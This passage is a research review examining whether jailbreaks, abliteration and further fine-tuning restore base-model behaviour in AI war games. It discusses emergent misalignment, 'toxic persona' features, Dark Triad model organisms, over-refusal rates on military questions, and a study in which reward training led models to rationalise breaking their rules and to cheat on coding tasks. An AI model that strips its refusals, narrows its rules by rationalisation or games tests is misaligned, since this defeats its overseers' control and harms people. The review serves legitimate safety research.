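Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. Under the strongest attack, Opus lost only 2%. Nikolić and colleagues had not found that larger models keep more of their accuracy, but they compared older models and used different attacks. Zhu's team also asked each question in ten ways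 and counted the best result, as a determined attacker would.

The jailbreaks tended to reduce performance more on tasks that needed more reasoning, which is the more relevant result for a war game. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average, even in a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. A player that has lost track of the rules can look very aggressive. GPT-4-Base launched nuclear strikes about as often as a player choosing at random would. If a jailbreak confused a tuned model badly enough, its launch rate could rise to the same level, making it look as though the base model's behavior had returned.

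### Removing refusals from the weights

Removing refusals by editing the weights avoids the confusion that a strange prompt can cause. The usual edit, popularly called abliteration, stops the network from writing along its refusal direction. It applies to every prompt, harmful or not, and also deletes part of anything else the network represents partly along that direction. The edit can therefore change more than refusals, although people who publish "uncensored" models often present the result as the same model minus the refusals.

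Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether the edit changes decisions unrelated to refusal. The study compared the original tuned versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 with an edited version of each. Each of the four models played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a share would rise or fall over the following week. The bets covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Both versions of a model read the same analysts' notes and debate transcript.

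Weekly changes in share prices are close to random, and no version beat the market, so a consistent difference between two versions should reflect their leanings rather than their knowledge. Neither original model refused any decision, so the edit had no refusals to remove. The table shows how the edited version of each model differed from the original.

| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
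| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own bet | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

The extra optimism is the most reliable result. Fafuła predicted it before the run, and it appeared in rising and falling markets and among large and medium-sized companies. He also made two other predictions. The one about very low confidence failed, and he treats the result on words of doubt as exploratory because he settled his list of those words only after the run.

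Gemma's average confidence fell only slightly after the edit, but the share of its decisions with a stated confidence of 0.60 or less nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%. When given the same decision five times, the edited model was still about as consistent as before, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to its behaviour.

Fafuła concludes that the edit damaged an unrelated part of the models' decision-making rather than releasing a hidden stance. He argues that a release should have raised confidence in both models. That doesn't quite follow, because the two base models could have different levels of confidence, and uncovering each would then move the tuned models in opposite directions. His better argument is that no refusal was holding the optimism back. A defender of the surface-layer view could still reply that tuning also added a general caution, which happens to share the refusal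 direction. Testing pretrained base models, which Fafuła did not do, could settle this, because an edit that uncovers an old inclination should bring the tuned model's bets closer to its base model's.

The study doesn't measure violence either. It covers one task and one role, in Polish, and both edited models came from the same supplier, whose procedure isn't fully public. But it shows that removing refusals can change a model's choices even in a task that produces no refusals, so refusal and choice can't be cleanly separated, at least with this tool.

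The same kind of edit can affect moral judgement, though how much depends on the model. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested edited models on whether everyday actions are wrong. Llama 3.1's score slipped from 60.2% to 59.4%. Qwen2.5's fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, because it now said that almost none of the actions were wrong. It still identified harm fairly well in multiple-choice questions. If this edited Qwen ordered an air strike, the order might come from its new tendency to approve of actions and be unrelated to how its base model would have played.

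### Refusals on military questions

The closest evidence about military use comes from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). The researchers all work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the military, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to refuse.

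Among 31 public models, refusal rates on these questions ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 33.5% and gave no response to another 12.8%, probably because of a filter outside the model. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% without written reasoning and 83.3% with it. The veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals, so these rates are much higher than a soldier would see on everyday questions.

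GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions, but in Touchent's board game it launched a nuclear strike in every run, even when it had already won. Its refusal rate was a very poor predictor of how peacefully it would play. This is consistent with Fafuła's result, because refusing a soldier's question and choosing a strike can vary separately from one model to another while still relying on some of the same mechanisms within each model.

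FitzGerald and colleagues then edited their own model, a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The share of questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, though it still refused 29%. Its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms. Stronger edits caused much larger losses. The table lists the edits from lightest to heaviest.

| Questions answered | Change on other military tasks | Change on general tasks |
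|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The heaviest edit produced fewer answers than the two lighter ones, so a stronger edit doesn't simply reveal more of what the model would do without refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues examined questions that a heavily edited model had started to get wrong, and found that its reasoning was as long as before but more often wrong. They conclude that a military model should not be trained to make such refusals in the first place.

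The 2% figure comes from other military tasks, which tested whether the model could answer correctly on subjects such as combat medicine, logistics and vehicle maintenance. It doesn't show that a light edit leaves the rest of the model unchanged, because a model can keep its knowledge of logistics while becoming more willing to bomb a port. Fafuła's edited Qwen followed its instructions as well as the original did, but its bets changed. Nobody has shown whether the edited military model became more violent.

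### Equally compliant, otherwise different

If removing refusals uncovers one hidden disposition, different ways of removing them should produce similar models. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests by training them to imitate harmful answers, by rewarding such answers in reinforcement learning, or by removing the refusal direction. All three methods produced models that scored close to the maximum for harmfulness.

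The models had little else in common. After imitation training, Llama solved 2.4% of a set of school maths problems, down from 76.9%, while the other two routes left its score almost unchanged. Models trained with reinforcement learning still recognised harmful requests about as well as the originals did, but complied with them. Models trained by imitation mostly lost the ability to recognise such requests.

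Kabir and Tiganj also instructed the models to reflect on safety before answering. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, this lowered Qwen's score from 5.0 to 1.0 when it had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 when it had been trained by imitation. They conclude that models trained by imitation no longer respond to such reminders. Their results for Llama don't support this, since the instruction lowered its scores by about the same amount after both kinds of training. They ran each kind of training once, with settings that weren't fully matched, so some of the differences between the two may be accidental.

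Compliance is not the same as violence, though a defender of the surface-layer view could say that compliance is the hidden disposition and the differences are side effects. After reinforcement learning, the models also claimed to have carried out actions they had no means of carrying out, and in nearly every test case they invented facts about things that don't exist. They would go along with almost anything. In a war game, such a model would probably do whatever its briefing seemed to call for, and might be gentle if the stated goal was peace. GPT-4-Base, by contrast, hardly seemed to follow its briefing at all.

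### A war game with three versions of one model

Nobody seems to have published a war game comparing a base model, its tuned version, and the tuned version with its refusals removed. It wouldn't be hard to run, because Jensen and colleagues have released their nuclear scenarios and prompts, and several developers release both base and tuned versions of their models.

The game needs the same safeguards as any comparison of checkpoints, such as a briefing that a base model can continue, shuffled options and one option that makes no sense. The sampling temperature must also stay fixed. Elbaum and Panter roughly halved one small model's escalation score by lowering the temperature or asking it to think about de-escalation, so an accidental difference in temperature or prompt could outweigh the effect of removing refusals. Fafuła had to discard one set of results because the edited Gemma came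 with an outdated template that garbled its instructions.

A fourth version, the tuned model with a random direction removed instead of the refusal direction, would help identify the cause. If that version also launched more often, the cause would be general damage.

Let B, T and E be the launch rates of the base, tuned and edited versions. The share of the original gap that the edit restores is

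(E − T) / (B − T)

Suppose the base model launches 7% of the time and the tuned model 0.1%. An edited model that launches 5% of the time has moved 71% of the way back to the base model's rate. One that launches 0.2% of the time has moved about 1% of the way back, or 16% if the rates are first converted to log-odds. Because the choice of scale can change the result this much, researchers should make it before they see the results. They should also vary the expected casualties to see whether the edited model's choices follow the base model's pattern or the tuned model's.

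The surface-layer view predicts a large share, but its defenders would have to say beforehand what the layer contains. Tuned models hardly ever refuse in these exercises. GLM, which gave the most unusable answers in Jensen's study, refused in 5 of roughly 47,600 answers. If the layer contains only refusals, removing it should change almost nothing, and the view can't explain why the tuned model was restrained. If the layer also contains a broader caution that depends on the refusal direction, launches should rise steeply, and the edited model should choose much as its base model does.

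If tuning changed the inclination, the share should be close to zero, and the edited model should give expected deaths as much weight as it did before the edit. Counting concessions would also be useful. None of Payne's tuned models ever chose one, so if a base model sometimes did, tuning would have made the models less willing to concede as well as less violent.

The character view's clearest prediction is that a model's behavior will change with its briefing. With no assigned personality, the edited model should still play as the considerate assistant and launch rarely. It might launch more often than the tuned model when told to play a ruthless general, if refusals had helped keep the assistant from fully entering that role. The base model should become about as restrained as the tuned one when its briefing describes a careful and humane official.

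Fafuła's result suggests that the edited models might launch more often than their base models, or more often in one family and less often in another, which none of the three views predicts. The edit itself would then be causing some of the violence. It could do this just by making the models more optimistic about winning. Most of the models in Chupilkin's study gave the probability of success more weight than anything else, and a model like that would start more wars if it rated its chances of winning higher, even if it gave casualties the same weight as before. Researchers could test this by running the game once with the chance of victory stated in the briefing and once with the model making its own forecast.

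## What further fine-tuning brings back, and what it creates

Removing a refusal direction is a narrow edit, whereas fine-tuning can change every parameter, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it. When a tuned model becomes harmful after further training, it may have returned to its base model's behaviour, lost its refusals and little else, or taken on a harmful character that neither the base model nor the tuned model usually showed.

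These outcomes would look different in a war game. GPT-4-Base often seemed to ignore the game, so a model that had truly reverted to it should show the same inattention as well as the launches. A model that had only lost its refusals would explain how to build a bomb but negotiate as before. A model with a new harmful character would understand the game and launch on purpose. Most studies of fine-tuning report a general harmfulness score, which would rise in all three cases.

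### Safety lost by accident

Researchers have known since 2023 that safety training is easy to undo. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that year. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) credit it with showing that as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety and that harmless data can also weaken it.

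Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model more likely to give harmful answers, which is harder to explain than a model learning to give them from harmful examples. Ordinary questions and answers contain no harmful behavior to imitate, so the direction of the change must come from the model. The model might tend to revert to its pretrained behavior, or its refusals might be a fragile habit that almost any training disturbs.

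### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that there is a pull, which they call elasticity. They start from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an efficient code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Lowering a model's training loss therefore shortens the compressed text.

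Everything a model has trained on can be thought of as one file that the model compresses. Its capacity is limited, so it can't fit every part perfectly, and it compresses the file most by fitting the largest part well. That part is the pretraining text, which is much larger than the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that spends on its metropolis, the pretraining text, before villages such as the alignment data.

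Their theorem concerns what happens when a small third dataset arrives. The model then compresses both of the older datasets less well, but not equally:

rate of loss on alignment data ≈ k · rate of loss on pretraining data, where k = size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

The relation holds up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and alignment 200 million, the ratio k is 10,000, and the model's fit to the alignment data should worsen thousands of times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

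The theorem describes a very simplified model. Text is a string of zeros and ones, which the model captures perfectly down to a fixed depth and not at all beyond it. The probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the main limitation of their theory.

A more serious problem is that the theorem ignores the order of training. It assumes the model trains on all three datasets together, with each weighted by its size. Real models train on them one after another, and the latest data have far more influence than their size suggests. LIMA's 1,000 examples could hardly have turned a base model into a passable assistant if each had no more influence than a sentence of pretraining text. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how quickly later training undoes earlier training.

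The theorem also doesn't show that the model returns to its behavior before alignment, because a model can lose its fit to the alignment data by moving toward the new data, whatever behavior those data teach. The argument is about compressing texts, whereas preference tuning learns from comparisons between texts. Both the theory and the accompanying experiments concern supervised fine-tuning.

### Resistance and rebound

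Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The one they call resistance is that moving a model back toward pretraining should be easier than moving it further away. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved copies after one third, two thirds and all of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and vice versa.

Going backward produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Llama-2-7B had a loss of 0.159 going back one step and 0.202 going forward on a set of general instructions. On the safety dataset, the loss was 0.3% to 17% lower going backward.

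This pattern doesn't require a pull toward pretraining, because the later copy had already trained on all of the earlier copy's data. The earlier copy's answers should therefore resemble data the later copy had trained on, while the earlier copy had never trained on the data behind the later copy's answers. None of the comparisons involved training a model back to the base model.

The other prediction, rebound, is that a model with more alignment training should revert faster under further fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started with better safety scores, lost them faster, and ended up worse. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (tested from 0.5 to 7 billion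 parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (tested from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

The faster drop fits the theory of elasticity, but the second round of training consisted of unsafe answers, so the models were also learning from those examples. Elasticity alone doesn't explain why the models with the most safe training ended up worst, because a spring stretched further should return faster but still come to rest in the same place.

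The experiments measure training loss, the sentiment of film reviews and the safety of answers to users, none of which involves violent choices. At most, they support elasticity in a model's answers to users, and the choices it makes when playing a head of state could follow a different pattern.

### A pull toward what?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that rebound works in both directions. They gave base models basic instruction training, trained them toward safe or misaligned behaviour, and then reversed the training. Safe models lost their safety within a few training steps, and misaligned models lost their misalignment just as readily.

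Their explanation doesn't need a memory of the pretraining text. In the simplest version of their theory, one part of the change in safety during further training depends only on the model's current habits. For a single next token, it is

rebound = −p · (sum of a²) + (1 − p) · (sum of u²)

Here p is the chance that the answer will be safe, a is the probability of each possible next token among safe answers, and u is that probability among unsafe answers. The sums are large when the model almost always picks the same token and small when its choice varies.

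Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers open with one of ten equally likely words. If every safe answer opens with the same word, the rebound is −0.89. If the safe answers also open with one of ten equally likely words, the rebound is −0.08, about eleven times weaker. The stock refusals that Qi and colleagues found in tuned Llama-2 and Gemma models should therefore be especially easy to lose in further fine-tuning.

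Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster during further fine-tuning, even when it used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Restraint in a crisis might last longer than a stock refusal if it takes many forms, though the study didn't test this.

Huang and colleagues also found that a model can keep traces of earlier training after its behaviour has reverted. They took models whose safety scores had fallen back to the starting level and trained them on the safe examples again. The longer a model had trained on those examples the first time, the faster it relearned them. The same was true of misalignment, so a repaired model could relapse after a few steps of training on unsafe examples. Two models with the same launch rate could therefore differ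 in how easily further training would change that rate. The study covered only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and Huang and colleagues treat their results as consistent with the theory rather than as measurements of the forces it describes.

Bach and colleagues come closest to measuring whether harmless training moves a model toward its base model. They took tuned versions of Qwen and Llama and trained them further on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly each would push on the model's parameters. They then measured how far each model's predictions were from those of its base version and its original tuned version. The table compares the results for strong-push examples with those for middling ones. The last column shows the percentage of attempts to get a harmful answer that succeeded. Before this training, it was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama.

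| Model and examples | Distance from base model | Distance from original tuned model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, strong push | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middling push | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strong push | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middling push | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

The examples that did the most damage also left the models closer to their base versions, as elasticity predicts. But the success rate of attacks on Llama rose almost fivefold while the model stayed much closer to its tuned version than to its base. That looks more like a loss of refusals than a return to the base model.

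Answer length may also explain the movement. Bach and colleagues found that the examples that pushed the model most strongly were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. Training on them may make a model terser, and so more like its base version, without reviving any of the base model's inclinations.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

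Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. One model trained only on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect can be large in small models too, and Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

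Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Their 44 test questions asked for such things as health advice, political opinions and plans for ruling the world. Some of the answers were violent, but the score covers misconduct in general, and none of the questions asked for a military decision.

### Has the old model come back?

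Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes such models' earlier alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return, rather than teaching them anything new. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-trained model, and the instruction-trained model after training on insecure code. He then measured how probable each version found a supplied answer about wishing to kill dangerous humans. The base version and the version trained on insecure code assigned it similarly high probabilities, while the instruction-trained version assigned it a much lower one.

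This comparison is useful because it includes a base model, which most studies of emergent misalignment lack. But, like the token comparison between Llama-2 and its chat version, it measures only how readily each model continues somebody else's text. After the words "I wish I could", the base and misaligned versions both spread their predictions over many words, including ominous ones like "erase", but so would a model whose predictions had merely become less certain.

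Some of Wang and colleagues' findings are hard to explain as a return to the base model. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not cause misalignment, even though it used as many examples and they were just as narrow. If any fine-tuning could bring back the base model's behavior, training on correct advice should have done so too. The exception was training on ordinary answers written by people, which made models mildly misaligned when it also made them slightly incoherent or when they were already slightly misaligned.

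A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests scored 7% on the misalignment test. The score came from a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model was not malicious in general. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. So a lack of refusals doesn't make a model malicious, and training on bad advice can make a model malicious even if it never learned to refuse. But this version was still a trained assistant, so the result can't rule out Giordani's broader idea that further training erodes the assistant's trained behavior as a whole.

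Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features. One feature became much more active in the misaligned models. They called it the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it responded mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models also wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona" before giving a bad answer.

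Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice produced the same kind of misalignment. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that the training draws on something the model already represents.

This supports the character view better than the idea of reversion. Suppose a base model writes as a warlord 10% of the time and preference tuning cuts that to 0.1%. If further training on bad advice then raised it to 40%, the model would write as a warlord four times as often as the base model did, even though it learned the character in pretraining.

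The harmful character probably varies between fine-tuned models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites further evidence against a general switch to an evil persona. In the cited research, the rate of harmful answers varied with a question's distance from the training data, and it varied differently when a prompt simply told the model to be evil.

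### Dark traits and moral dilemmas

The evidence closest to violence comes from *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The Dark Triad is a set of three personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends). The researchers trained seven already tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires that measure these traits, answered as someone with very strong Dark Triad traits would answer them. The smallest dataset had only 36 items.

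They then gave the models 20 moral dilemmas and asked whether to carry out a harmful action. In half, the harm would prevent something worse. In the other half, neither a strict moral rule nor weighing the consequences would justify the harm.

| Share of harmful actions endorsed | Original tuned models | After training on dark traits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm not justified by its consequences | 22.3% | 44.3% |
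| Harm that prevents something worse | 49.6% | 71.9% |

The rates of useful and pointless harm both rose by about 22 percentage points, so the gap between them stayed at about 27 points. The models had become more willing to do both kinds of harm, but they still distinguished between them as well as before. The training raised the log-odds of each by about 1, so it seems to have lowered the models' general resistance to harm while leaving the weight they gave to its benefits roughly the same.

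Every dilemma asks whether to do the harmful thing, so a new habit of saying yes would produce the same pattern. The researchers balanced the training answers between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", which makes such a habit less likely. But almost any fine-tuning might weaken chat models' bias toward "no" and toward inaction. Dilemmas in which the harm happens unless the model stops it would distinguish between the two explanations.

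The study uses "base models" to mean the original tuned models, so its results can't show whether the dark versions moved toward the pretrained models they came from. The transfer is also less surprising than in emergent misalignment, because a questionnaire about psychopathy describes a callous person more directly than incorrect advice about brakes does. Still, training the models only to rate statements changed their decisions about hurting people, so a small amount of training that describes a character can change how a model chooses.

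### Models that have been bad and then good

An emergently misaligned model is easy to improve. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found a less complete recovery in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers to the same questions or secure code for the same tasks. They measured how harmful the models' answers were and how often the models chose the harmful option when asked what they would prefer to do. Both scores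 run from 0 to 1, and the table gives averages over the three sizes.

| Measure and training subject | Original | After bad examples | After good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmful intentions, trivia | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Harmful answers, code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions, code | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Further fine-tuning the trivia models on good examples undid about 90% of the rise in the harmful intentions they reported, but only 44% of the rise in their harmful answers.

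The scoring exaggerates the difference somewhat. To score harmful answers, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and kept only the worst. A model that gives a harmful answer 6% of the time has about a 46% chance of giving at least one in ten tries, so a score of 0.43 could come from a model that behaves well most of the time. Recovery also varied with model size. The largest GPT-4.1 had become the most harmful after the trivia training, but its score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smaller ones recovered much less.

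A realigned model therefore differs from both the original and the misaligned version. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, too, training that restored good behaviour left traces of the bad training, and a few more bad examples could reactivate them.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

If tuning changes what a model is inclined to do, a model with a well-taught character might resist training that contradicts it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already tuned. They trained it further on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. They included the last two because the original model had neither preference, so any change would be easy to see. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers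 to requests disguised in a particular way, while still penalizing harmful answers to plain requests.

In the original model, the share of disguised requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. In the character-trained models, it reached 60% over the same period and was nearly as high as the original model's by 120 steps. Rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, but the rate still reached 65%. The rate rose about as slowly in a model whose constitution had no rule against harm as in the other character-trained models, so that rule can't have caused the delay.

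In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued in their reasoning that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did not bring back their refusals.

After further training, the models still cited the rules and reasoned from them, but had learned to read them so narrowly that they excluded almost nothing. This differs from the simple surface-layer view, in which further training strips the rules away. A model playing a head of state could read a rule against killing civilians just as narrowly, by deciding that the people in a port city are supporting the war. It would still state concern for civilians but lose most of the restraint that should follow. A monitor could look for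 such narrow readings in the written reasoning, although that reasoning may be an excuse for a decision the network has already made.

This training created little that resembles emergent misalignment. The models almost never became broadly malicious, and they answered plain harmful requests only slightly more often than before. They took harmful actions somewhat more often in a separate test of agent misconduct. The main effect was a loss of refusals in one setting, a much narrower change than a new character or a return to the base model.

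Some of the character also survived. After the same training, the original model lied more on a test of honesty, while the character-trained models hardly did. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on these tasks, but on unrelated written tasks they cheated about half as often as the original model. The results come from one fairly small model, with one run of character training for each constitution, and the researchers call their rewards for harmful answers very contrived.

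### Which training lasts?

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character training persists mainly in behaviour that later training does not reward. Other work from 2026 is only partly consistent with this.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment training that held up under opposition. The researchers, at OpenAI, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about risk. The resulting model did better than one trained for equally long on the usual data alone in 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and helpfulness. When the added conversations were limited to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

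They then trained the first of these models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its alignment scores fell less than the comparison model's and stayed higher. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that further work must isolate the cause. The tests covered deception, cheating and similar misconduct, so a model could do well on them and still readily order an air strike. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11, so improvement in one kind of conduct may not mean improvement in another.

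*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026), by a team led by Tomek Korbak, reports a much weaker result. The team took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly. A third copy got no such documents. All three then had instruction-style training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

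The three models still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. They were about equally well aligned when tested as agents, and on one chat test the model that had read about bad AIs behaved better than the one that had read about good AIs. The later training didn't reward misconduct, so the effects of early training can fade even when nothing opposes them. The experiment deliberately left out safety training, and an assistant that gets it might keep more of what it learned from the documents.

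A small share of opposing examples in later fine-tuning can also undo such training, as happened with Baines and colleagues' ship-dispatcher models when 2% of their later examples favoured profit.

The kind of training may explain some of these differences. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the model's own conduct, while the OpenAI documents described what fictional AIs did. Kutasov and colleagues found that good reasons carried over better than examples of good choices, but in Khursheed's experiments, including reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference. No study has compared these methods on one model with the same later training.

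Even within a single model, it is hard to predict which learned preferences will last. In Khursheed's experiments, the same training taught a preference for certain cheeses and a preference for America. The cheese preference mostly survived later reinforcement learning, but the preference for America often eroded, whether or not the later rewards opposed the constitution, and even when they still favoured it. A learned preference for negotiation over air strikes could likewise either last or erode.
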